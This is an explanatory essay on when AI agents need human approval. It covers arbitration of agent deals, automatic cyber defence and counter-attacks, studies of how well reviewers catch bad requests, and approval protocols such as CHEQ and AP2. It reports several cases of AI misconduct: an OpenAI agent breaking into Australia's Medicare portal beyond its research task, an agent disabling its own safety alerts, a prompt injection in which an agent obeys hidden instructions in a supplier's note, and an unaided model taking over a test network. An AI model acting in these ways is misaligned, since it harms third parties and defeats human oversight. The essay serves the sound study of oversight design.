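The same could happen in health insurance. A patient can use AI to write an appeal against a denial that the insurer's software helped produce. The case for letting the patient's agent help is strong, because an ill person may lack the energy or expertise to write an appeal, and missing the deadline could mean paying for the treatment. The patient should still read the letter, since a symptom invented by the agent could damage an otherwise good appeal.

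The strict rule, read literally, would probably cover neither the denial nor the appeal, because the denial is a response to a request for payment and the appeal is a response to the denial. But agents should have more freedom to appeal than to deny, since a mistaken appeal takes up some of the insurer's time, while a mistaken denial can leave someone without treatment. If only one of them needs a person's approval, it should be the denial.

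### What would an arbitrator need?

When two companies can't settle a dispute that their agents started, they may have to take it to arbitration. Many business contracts require this, which means the parties agree to accept a neutral person's decision instead of going to court.

The American Arbitration Association and its international division have begun to plan for disputes over agents' deals. In April 2026, AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* introduced a paper by the association's president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman. They argue that the market is unlikely to produce the legal arrangements that agents need, and that if companies wait, courts and regulators will apply rules designed for people, with expensive and unpredictable results. McCormack and Hoffman want the companies that build these systems to work out the arrangements in advance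 with the institutions that support them.

AAA-ICDR makes its money from resolving disputes, so it has an interest in this conclusion. There is also more law in this area than the argument implies, since US statutes already let agents form binding contracts that nobody has reviewed. But the argument does raise real practical questions, because an arbitrator has to find out what the agents agreed to, who authorised them, what terms applied and which country's law governs the deal. If the only record is a long exchange between two models, the companies may spend more on reconstructing the deal than it was worth.

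A record that a human approved the original contract would help in a dispute. Two companies could separately specify in their contract when a claim needs human approval. They could let their agents report defects, exchange records and propose settlements without it. This would protect rights that depend on prompt notice and might resolve most problems before lawyers get involved.

The contract could require a named person to approve a large claim before an agent starts arbitration. That person would first see the evidence, the likely cost to each side and the best settlement offer so far. The other company's agent could file a basic response at once, so that its company wouldn't lose by default while a manager read the claim. These steps would cost more than a $300 refund, so the agents could settle a dispute of that size themselves, within limits that both companies had set beforehand.

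## Should an agent be able to respond to a cyber attack unasked?

A company can usually wait a day for a manager to approve filing a claim, but it may have less than an hour to respond to an intruder in its network. The harm from waiting depends on the response, and several of the most useful responses don't involve dealing with anyone outside the company.

| Response | Whose system does it change? | Can the company undo it? | Does it open a dealing with an outside party? |
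|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating one of its own computers | Its own | Yes, usually within minutes | No |
| Disabling an account | Its own | Yes, though somebody may lose a morning's work | No |
| Shutting down a service that others rely on | Its own | It can restart the service but can't recover missed orders or appointments | No |
| Blocking another party's traffic | Its own, but the other party can't get through | Usually | Yes |
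| Acting inside someone else's system | The other party's | Often not | Yes |

Isolating a computer means cutting it off from the network so that an intruder can't use it to reach other machines. If the alarm was false, an engineer reconnects it. At the other extreme, an agent might break into the server an attack came from to delete stolen files or disable the machine.

The strict rule would not require approval for the first three responses, because they don't involve dealing with an outside party. But the third can do more damage than the fourth. If a hospital's agent shuts down the appointment system on a false alarm, patients miss treatment, whereas blocking a stranger's traffic for an hour may harm nobody.

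The strict rule also works badly for the last two responses. A company can easily lift a block, so blocking would rarely count as irreversible. The rule covers only first moves, so an agent that broke into an intruder's system in response to a break-in could claim to be exempt. The agent would also have to know whether the intruder was software or a person.

### How fast do intruders move?

The best figures come from firms that investigate break-ins. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, mostly at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Google's Mandiant in 2025. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) draws on over 750 major incidents. ReliaQuest's *2026 Annual Cyber Threat Report* (2026) gives the most direct measure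 of how quickly intruders spread. All four firms sell protection against fast attackers, so they have some interest in reporting alarming numbers.

| What the firm measured | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to spread within the network | 34 minutes on average, 4 minutes at the fastest | ReliaQuest |
| Entry to the first attempt on the server that manages accounts | Median of 3.4 hours | Sophos |
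| Entry to data theft, fastest cases only | 72 minutes | Palo Alto Networks |
| One criminal group's entry to its hand-off to another | Median of 22 seconds, down from over 8 hours in 2022 | Kutscher |
| Entry to detection | Median of 3 days | Sophos |
| Entry to detection | Median of 14 days | Kutscher |

The hand-off can take only 22 seconds because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the second group can start work as soon as it connects. The 22 seconds is not the time intruders take to cross a network.

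Suppose a company's software spots an average intruder after 10 minutes, and an engineer takes another 15 to approve isolating the computer. That leaves 9 minutes before the intruder spreads to other computers. The fastest intruder would have spread before the software spotted it. Approval also takes longer at night, and Sophos found that 88% of ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's files until they pay, were launched outside business hours.

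The longest delay usually comes before anyone notices the attack. In the cases Sophos studied, data theft typically happened about three days after the attack began and less than two hours before detection. An agent that reacted instantly to the alarm would have been too late to prevent the theft. Finding intruders sooner could save days, compared with the minutes or hours saved by removing the wait for approval.

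These figures mostly describe attacks run by people. In its cases for that year, Sophos confirmed only one use of generative AI by an attacker, a faked video that the victim quickly reported.

*AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes a campaign that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hit at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations. At one of them, the attacker's agent changed tactics 29 seconds after the defences blocked it, too quickly for an engineer to reliably approve a new response. Seventeen minutes later, the agent had stolen login data from a central server.

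Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC says the attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster and more cheaply. Fixing those weaknesses would help a company whether or not its agent is allowed to respond to attacks unasked.

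### A network takeover for $168

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the best evidence of what an attacking agent can now do by itself. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on AISI's hardest simulated company network, which had stronger security than its earlier ones. AISI had not planted a way in.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, with no human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The first time a model beat AISI's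 simulation of a small, weakly defended network was only in April.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions will do. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The test therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-6.2 Astra would beat a company that isolates computers and disables accounts as soon as it notices something suspicious.

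Someone could approve dozens of responses in 15 hours if the company noticed the attack early. But even a long attack can include moments when seconds matter, as in the Argentine case.

The low cost is a bigger problem for human approval. For $10,000, an attacker could run 59 attempts at once at the median price, perhaps against 59 companies. A firm that investigates break-ins for many small businesses might then have to approve responses for all of them on the same night.

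### False alarms

The NCSC has also made a strong case for caution. In *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out his reasons. An attack either works or doesn't, which gives software a clear signal to learn from, but defence often provides no such signal. If an agent blocks something and nothing bad follows, it may have stopped an attack, or there may never have been one.

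Mistakes also do more harm to the defender than to the attacker. An attacker may lose very little when an attack fails, but a defender works on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can stop the business as effectively as an intruder would. Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it.

False alarms are common. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that 94.1% of AI-related security alerts were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks. An agent that acted on all of these alerts would be wrong about 16 times for each time it was right. A well-designed agent would be more selective, and other kinds of alert may be more reliable.

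Even that might be acceptable for a cheap response. If isolating a laptop costs $50 in lost work, acting on every alert is worthwhile if each correct isolation prevents more than about $811 of damage (50 × 94.1 ÷ 5.8). Stopping a real intruder could easily save that much. If shutting down the ordering system costs $100,000, each correct shutdown would have to prevent about $1.6 million of damage. An agent can therefore isolate a laptop on weak evidence, but it needs much better evidence to shut down the ordering system.

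Companies rarely publish how often their automatic containment acts on the wrong target, although some large failures have become public. In April 2010, an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to misidentify a core Windows file as a virus and quarantine it. As a result, computers at hospitals, universities and businesses kept restarting. A person asked to approve the quarantine would probably have agreed, since the software had labeled the file a virus. Testing the update on a few computers first would have revealed the mistake.

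An agent that can cancel its own command can't necessarily undo the command's effects. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. Although the update wasn't a containment action, it shows how hard reversing one can be.

### Wrong targets

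A company can isolate one of its own computers without knowing who attacked it, because isolation works equally well whoever the attacker is. The attacker's identity matters much more when the company acts against somebody else's system.

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into US military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but the culprits were two teenagers in California and an Israeli teenager who had helped them. Some attackers also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics imitated the work of North Korean hackers, but US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers.

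Even if a defender correctly traces an attack to a machine, the machine's owner may be another victim. In January 2024, US authorities disclosed that hackers backed by the Chinese state had hidden their activity behind hundreds of hijacked routers in American homes and small offices. A defender who disabled one of those routers might have cut off its owner's internet connection, and the hackers could have switched to another router. The FBI instead got a court's permission to remove the malware from the hijacked routers.

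Human approval doesn't always protect third parties. In June 2014, a US judge let Microsoft take control of about two dozen web domains owned by No-IP because criminals were using them to spread malware. Microsoft planned to block the criminals and let everyone else through, but its system couldn't handle the traffic. No-IP said millions of innocent customers' addresses stopped working. The judge had heard only Microsoft's side before approving the plan. Similarly, a manager approving a defensive strike would usually hear only from the company's own agent.

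### The Medicare breach

An agent can also enter another organisation's system without having been attacked. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the Australian prime minister gave the date of the breach as 18 June, which was the date in the United States at the time.

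Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent's job was to research medical spending, so this was not a defensive response. It was an internal agent without the safeguards OpenAI's public models typically have. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health body, it turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or login details.

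The government learned of the breach nearly three months later:

| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
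| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| 19 September | By now the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials know |

Requiring human approval before the agent entered another organisation's system could have prevented the breach, because a person would presumably have refused. But the agent, or software monitoring it, would first have had to recognise that it was about to break in. Blocking every website except those on an approved list would not have depended on the agent's judgement.

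The breach also shows what could go wrong if a defending agent struck back by itself. If Services Australia had run such an agent, the agent would have seen somebody taking files from a government health system before dawn, and could not easily have told whether the intruder was a research project or a foreign spy agency. An attack on the source might have damaged computers belonging to OpenAI or to a company that hosts its systems. Blocking the traffic would have stopped the intruder without that risk.

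Other defenders could face the same confusion. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Asking the other side for an explanation can be slow, as OpenAI's email went unread for a day and a half.

### What does the law say about striking back?

In the United States, a company that breaks into its attacker's computer may well commit a crime itself. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. It also prohibits intentionally damaging a computer by sending it code or commands. The act exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies but has no exception for victims.

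A manager's approval doesn't make a counter-attack legal, because only the target computer's owner, or somebody with legal authority over it, can authorise access. The approval could even hurt the company in court, as evidence that it acted deliberately.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 made a similar distinction. It let companies take defensive measures on their own systems, and on other people's with written consent. It didn't protect measures that gave a company unauthorised access to someone else's system or substantially harmed that system.

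Some members of Congress have tried to give victims more freedom to respond. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which Representative Tom Graves introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have let victims enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, interrupt the attack or monitor the attacker's behaviour. The bill didn't protect victims from lawsuits, and it required them to notify the FBI first. That requirement would at least have involved a person before each operation, but that person wouldn't necessarily have had to approve it.

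Governments once commissioned privateers, private ships that could lawfully attack enemy ships. Representative David Schweikert's Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act, introduced in August 2025, would similarly let the president commission private operators to act against foreign cybercriminals. The commission would give an operator standing permission, so it might not need approval for each act.

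Neither bill appears to have become law. Schweikert's will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its current term ends in early January 2027.

The US military's policy on human control of autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, doesn't require human approval for cyber attacks. The January 2023 version requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. Other rules, many of them classified, govern military cyber operations.

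A rule requiring human approval before an agent acts inside someone else's system would add little for private companies in the United States, because the law already forbids most such actions. It would matter more for governments, which can lawfully authorise such operations, and for companies if Congress legalised counter-attacks.

### Contain at home, ask before going further

One sensible rule would let an agent automatically contain an attack on its own company's systems, but require a human decision before it acts on anybody else's. Speed helps most in containment, and the company can contain an attack without knowing who the attacker is. If the agent makes a mistake while acting on other people's systems, it hurts someone who never agreed to the risk.

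The division needs an exception for an organisation's own services that others rely on. The NCSC suggests judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one laptop is low-risk on all five criteria, but shutting down a hospital's appointment system is high-risk on most of them. This supports the Five Eyes agencies' advice to get approval for high-impact actions.

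Even then, waiting isn't always right. Suppose an alarm about a company's ordering system has an even chance of being genuine. A needless shutdown costs $100,000, and an engineer would spot half of the false alarms, so asking the engineer first saves $25,000 on average. If a real intruder could do less than $50,000 of extra damage during the wait, the agent should ask. If the intruder could destroy the company's backups in that time, the agent should probably shut the system down and wake the engineer afterwards.

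A second exception should let agents block connections temporarily. Palo Alto Networks found that attackers used other companies' online software in 23% of incidents, so a company may have to cut a supplier's connection quickly. The block is a dealing with an outside party, but the company can restore the connection when the danger has passed. The agent should tell the supplier immediately and let a person decide whether to keep the block, since a supplier that can't deliver orders may lose money within hours.

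Blocking on a national scale needs more care. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the NCSC's plan for a British cyber defence system includes automatically blocking known malicious domains and networks. A legitimate online shop blocked by mistake could lose most of its British customers at once, so the system would need a quick way for the shop to complain to a person who could unblock it.

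The NCSC expects to go further eventually. Computer Weekly reports that it envisages agents that find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing human intervention. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* explains that this is because attackers may "move at machine speed". This is in tension with Chismon's view that a human must weigh each action, but he was describing what is safe now. He says that making autonomous defence safe enough to deploy is still unsolved.

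### Is this still too slow?

Defenders facing automated attackers might object that any human decision comes too late. If an attacking agent changes tactics in 29 seconds, a person deciding whether to disable its server will always be too slow.

This objection is a strong reason to let the agent contain an attack by isolating computers without approval, but a weaker reason to let it strike back without approval. If an attempt costs $168, an attacker who loses one rented or hijacked machine can start again from another. Deleting stolen files from the attacker's server may not help much either, because the company can't tell whether the attacker has already copied them.

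Some attacks do need a quick response outside the company. In a flood attack, thousands of hijacked devices send so much traffic that they fill a company's internet connection. Isolating the company's own computers doesn't help, but its internet provider can filter the traffic before it arrives. The company and the provider can agree in advance that the company's software may request this filtering at any hour and the provider's software may grant it. They can then respond as fast as the attack without breaking into the hijacked devices.

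The objection is most convincing when lives are at risk, for example if an attacker is shutting down a power grid and the only way to stop the attack is to disable a server abroad. A government might reasonably authorize its own agency in advance to do that. It would be much harder to justify giving the same authority to every electricity company's agent, because a wrong guess about who owns the server could start a conflict between states.

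Faster counter-attacks could also make an exchange more violent. SIPRI describes how a defending agent might learn that active defence protects its network better than passive defence, while the attacking agent learns to attack more aggressively. Each would have a reason to escalate, and the models in Payne's war games rarely backed down. If only one side pauses for a human decision, it may be at some disadvantage, but it gets a chance to notice if the original attack was a test gone wrong.

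An attacker who learns what triggers automatic containment can trick a company into shutting down its own computers. Limiting how many computers an agent can isolate by itself would reduce the damage. For example, an agent could isolate up to 20 of a company's 1,000 computers, then keep those isolated and call an engineer before isolating any more. A fast intruder might reach a few extra machines before the engineer responds, but a false alarm would leave the other 980 computers usable.

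## Does human approval catch bad decisions?

Human approval protects against bad decisions only to the extent that the reviewer can spot a bad request. An engineer who gets a call at 3 a.m. can approve whatever the agent proposes and go back to sleep, which gives the company a record of approval but no extra protection. Researchers have recently begun to measure how well reviewers spot bad requests.

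Automation bias, or trusting automated output too much, can affect even the first request. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains why agents make it worse. People may wonder whether an unexpected email is safe, but when they have given an agent a job, they mainly want to know whether it's done. Alert fatigue develops more slowly, as people stop reading warnings after fifty harmless ones. An accountant who approves one payment a week may have automation bias, while one who approves 200 a day probably has both problems.

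### What a 93% approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needs the user's approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of approval requests, and over time they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% approval rate doesn't prove this by itself, because careful and careless reviewers can both have that rate. If 60 of 1,000 requests are bad, a careful reviewer might refuse 50 of them and 20 good ones. A careless reviewer who refuses 70 requests at random would also approve 93%, but would stop only about four bad ones.

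To find out whether human approval catches bad decisions, somebody has to know which requests were bad. A company can plant bad requests and have software block any that the reviewer approves. It can also audit approved requests later, though an audit won't show how the refused deals would have turned out.

Planted errors should break a clear rule, such as a spending limit, because people often disagree about what is risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports only moderate agreement among reviewers who rated 125 agent actions. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

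### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. It argues that a legal duty to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells the agent, so it would benefit if lawmakers agreed. Still, the rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users haven't stopped caring, although they may also be interrupting more because they give the agent harder work.

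Watching an agent and stepping in when needed works well for programming, because a developer can usually restore a file. It doesn't help once the agent has wired $50,000 to a stranger. Anthropic's data are therefore a good argument against requiring approval for everything, but a weak one against requiring it for irreversible acts.

Irreversible actions also seem to be rare. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of an outside tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude classified the calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. But nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and an agent that places orders would probably have a much higher share of irreversible ones.

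### Ten hours of requests

If an agent sends 200 requests a day and each takes three minutes to check, the reviewer needs ten hours a day. If only 0.8% of those requests involve irreversible acts and the agent asks only about them, the reviewer gets one or two requests a day and spends about five minutes on them. Even if 10% of a purchasing agent's acts were irreversible, checking them would take an hour a day.

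A large company could still have too many approval requests. If its agents take 20,000 actions a day and 0.8% need approval, that makes 160 requests, or eight hours of work. Adding the strict rule's high-stakes condition would reduce that further.

Sending reviewers fewer requests may also improve each review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares a system that asks a person to review five actions a day with one that asks for 500. Routine requests in the second system use up the attention the reviewer needs to catch a dangerous one, even though that system looks safer. This result comes from a model of reviewers, not from a test on people.

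A person or program has to sort the actions first, and may sort them wrongly. Cursor, a coding tool, has a mode in which a model checks actions that need judgement. Its maker reports that only about 7% of chats in this mode lead to an interruption, but that figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions got through.

### When researchers plant the errors

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful experiment for judging the strict rule. Eighty volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half the requests were harmful.

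Many of the harmful requests looked innocent on their own. In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoices into a file. It then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a person who sees only this last step has no reason to refuse.

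The researchers gave each group of 20 people a different screen:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the act | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the act's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

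With the short description, people approved more than half the harmful requests. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. Rearranging the same facts also seemed to help, but the groups were small, and the true effect could plausibly range from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. Rearranging made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps; people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either arrangement.

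*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people programmed with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults passed all the automatic checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that those checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

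A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a task with an obvious fault, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and across all tasks, having seen an obvious fault made no difference.

Li and colleagues tested conditions closer to ordinary use by not telling people to look for harm. Their 303 participants worked with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised, then answered whether anything had seemed unusual. Among those shown a single notice at the start, 8.6% spotted a problem. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25%. These figures are rough because the paper gives two different sets of group sizes.

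The alert helped most when people could check the answer easily. For web searches, it raised the share of people who noticed a problem from 9.8% to 50%. When a compromised travel agent inflated a competitor's price to push its preferred seller, the share rose only from 7.9% to 15%. This weakens the case for sign-off on purchases, because a reviewer has to look up the competitor's price to catch this trick.

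The three experiments used different tasks, so we can't rank their results precisely. But people did worst when nobody had told them to expect trouble, which is worrying because most approvals at work happen that way.

### What helps a reviewer?

An agent's own account of its work is a poor basis for approval. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used a web agent for tasks that included ordering a pizza. One participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket, but the basket contained only two.

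The same researchers later built a screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's wrong answer than people using the old screen.

Anthropic found something similar with automated reviewers. It hides Claude's explanations from the model that checks Claude's actions, so that Claude can't persuade it to approve them. When Anthropic showed the checking model the explanations and the output of Claude's tools, the model did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised.

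An approval request for forty servers should therefore take the price, seller and quantity directly from the order and show the manager's original limit next to them. Hossain and colleagues' results support both measures, but they tested the limit together with a full log, so we can't tell how much the limit helped by itself.

The reviewer's knowledge probably matters too. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference. Li and colleagues found that technical experts noticed slightly fewer problems than other users, perhaps because they judged the quality of the work and trusted the process behind it. A company buying servers should choose a reviewer who knows servers, but shouldn't assume this is enough.

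IMDA suggests written reasons for high-risk approvals, but none of these studies tested them. Requiring reasons can also push people toward the wrong decision. In the RealPage case, managers allegedly had to justify refusals but not acceptances, which made accepting easier. Requiring a reason to approve would at least make refusing the easier choice.

IMDA also recommends tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. An override rate has the same weakness as the 93% approval rate, because it doesn't show whether the refusals were right. Response times are a little more informative, since a manager who approves a $60,000 contract in two seconds hasn't read it. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. But none of these studies tested whether tracking response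 times improves decisions, and reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a request open without reading it.

Planted errors are a better measure, but a company needs many of them. A reviewer who catches 15 out of 20 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

For important acts, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests adding a second human reviewer. Suppose two people use the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, and either can refuse a request. If they make mistakes independently, they would let through about 6% of harmful requests, compared with 24% for one reviewer, but they would also refuse 26% of sound ones. In practice, they would probably miss some of the same things because they are looking at the same screen.

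### Tying approval to one act

A person's good decision is wasted if the agent then does something else. Rosenberg, White and Jennings (2025) proposed a way to prevent this in *CHEQ*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. They describe a traveller who discusses business and economy class with an agent at length, then says "go ahead and book it". The agent books business class, which the traveller can't afford.

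With CHEQ, the booking would work like this:

1. The agent sends the booking to the airline's system, which recognises that the request comes from an agent.
2. The airline puts the booking on hold and returns a link to a confirmation page.
3. The traveller opens the page and logs in. The page is separate from the agent, so the agent's model can't alter it.
4. The page shows the exact terms, which it gets from the airline with the airline's digital signature. They include the flight number, date and price.
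5. If the traveller accepts, the confirmation service adds its own signature and the airline completes the booking.

The approval covers one transaction, and the design is supposed to stop an agent from reusing an old approval. The approval also gives the seller evidence that the buyer agreed, which would help the copper supplier whose customer later claims that nobody approved the order.

CHEQ doesn't check that whoever logs in is human, so an agent with its manager's password could approve its own purchase. It also relies on the seller to recognise agents, and some agents don't identify themselves. The draft left the details of the signatures unfinished, reported no tests and expired in January 2026. Accurate terms also don't guarantee a good decision. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people who saw the exact details, but no limits or history, approved 43% of harmful requests.

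Approval also has to be explicit. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent, told not to send workplace chat messages, switched off security alerts, perhaps because it treated the instruction as permission. Anthropic has seen its software reviewer make a related mistake. When it let a dangerous action through, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

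### When does approval pay?

Hossain and colleagues' results provide the catch rates for the earlier sign-off formula. With the short description, reviewers stopped 45% of harmful requests and wrongly refused 8.3% of sound ones. With the best screen, they stopped 75.8% of harmful requests and wrongly refused 14.2% of sound ones.

Suppose 2% of an agent's proposed purchases are bad, a good purchase earns the company $100, and a reviewer's time costs $1 a minute. If a bad purchase costs $10,000, the short description prevents losses of 0.02 × 0.45 × $10,000 = $90 per request. Wrong refusals cost 0.98 × 0.083 × $100, or about $8, and the reviewer's time costs 27 cents. The company gains about $82 per request. The same calculation for both screens gives:

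| Screen | Bad purchase costs $500 | Bad purchase costs $10,000 | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | Company loses $4 per request | Company gains $82 per request | About $940 |
| Best screen | Company loses $7 per request | Company gains $137 per request | About $950 |

The best screen has an advantage when a mistake is expensive, but it doesn't make approval worthwhile for smaller purchases, because people using it also refused more sound requests.

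The reviewer's time adds little to the cost here. Wrong refusals add far more, but a company can often reduce that cost by letting the agent correct the request and try again. If a wrong refusal costs only $10 in delay, approval breaks even with either screen when a bad purchase costs about $125.

These catch rates are probably too optimistic for everyday work, because half the requests in the experiment were harmful. If only 2% of everyday requests are harmful, a reviewer with the best screen would see 20 harmful requests in every 1,000. At the measured rates, they would stop 15 of those and also refuse 139 sound ones. About nine in ten refusals would be mistakes, and a reviewer who kept hearing complaints about them would probably start approving more requests, including harmful ones.

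If the reviewer then stops only 8.6% of bad purchases, and each bad purchase costs $10,000, approval would still prevent about $17 of losses per request, far more than the reviewer's time costs. The 8.6% is the share of people who noticed a problem in Li and colleagues' study with a single notice. It may be too high, since people who notice a problem may not refuse the purchase.

So careless approval can still be worth having when the possible loss is very large, as long as the company doesn't relax its other checks. If it dropped an automatic price check that stopped a different 20% of bad purchases, it would lose $40 per request to gain $17 from approval.

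### Is a poor check better than none?

Human approval can help even when the reviewer misses the error, because while the agent waits, somebody else may notice the problem or the seller may correct a price. A fixed delay would do the same without taking up anyone's time. In cyber defence, however, slowing the agent down may only help the intruder.

Approval also creates a record for any later dispute, but the record is much more useful if it includes exactly what the reviewer saw, not just that they clicked "approve".

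The third defence is that approval makes somebody responsible. A manager who will have to explain a $60,000 mistake may read the request more carefully than one who won't. This is plausible, though none of these experiments tested it.

The company may be making the approver take the blame without giving them a real chance to judge. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that describing an agent's steps and plans can create an "illusion of accountability", because people still can't check the work effectively.

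A clerk who gets 200 requests in an eight-hour day, and needs three minutes to check each one properly, can check only 160. The clerk has to approve or refuse the other 40 unread, and would probably soon be fired for refusing them all. If the clerk approves one that turns out to be a disaster, the record will show the clerk's name, even though a manager chose the workload.

A fair rule would hold the reviewer responsible only if they had the relevant terms, enough time and the freedom to refuse. Otherwise, whoever set up the approval process should be responsible. The company's records of how many requests reviewers received and how quickly they responded would help to show who was responsible.

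## What could replace case-by-case approval?

Instead of approving 200 purchases a day, a reviewer could give a standing mandate by approving a set of limits once and letting software check each purchase against them. In the server purchase, only the buyer's agent checked the limit, but newer payment systems require another party to check it at the time of purchase.

### Payment mandates

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents. Version 0.2 lets an agent complete a purchase while its user is away, as Google explained when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards association.

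One of Google's examples is a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would work roughly like this:

1. The agent repeats back what it understood. The user approves the conditions on a screen that no language model controls.
2. The approval creates two signed "open" mandates. One covers what the agent may buy, and the other covers how it may pay.
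3. When the tickets go on sale, the seller signs a description of the exact order. The agent then signs "closed" mandates for that order.
4. The seller checks the order against the user's conditions, and the company that supplies the card details checks the payment. Both must use ordinary software for this, not a language model. If either check fails, the purchase stops.

The mandate blocks a purchase from the wrong seller, of the wrong item or above the limit, and it also expires. A sample in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives an agent one hour to buy one pair of limited-edition trainers from one shop, and the agent completes the $199 purchase 19 seconds later.

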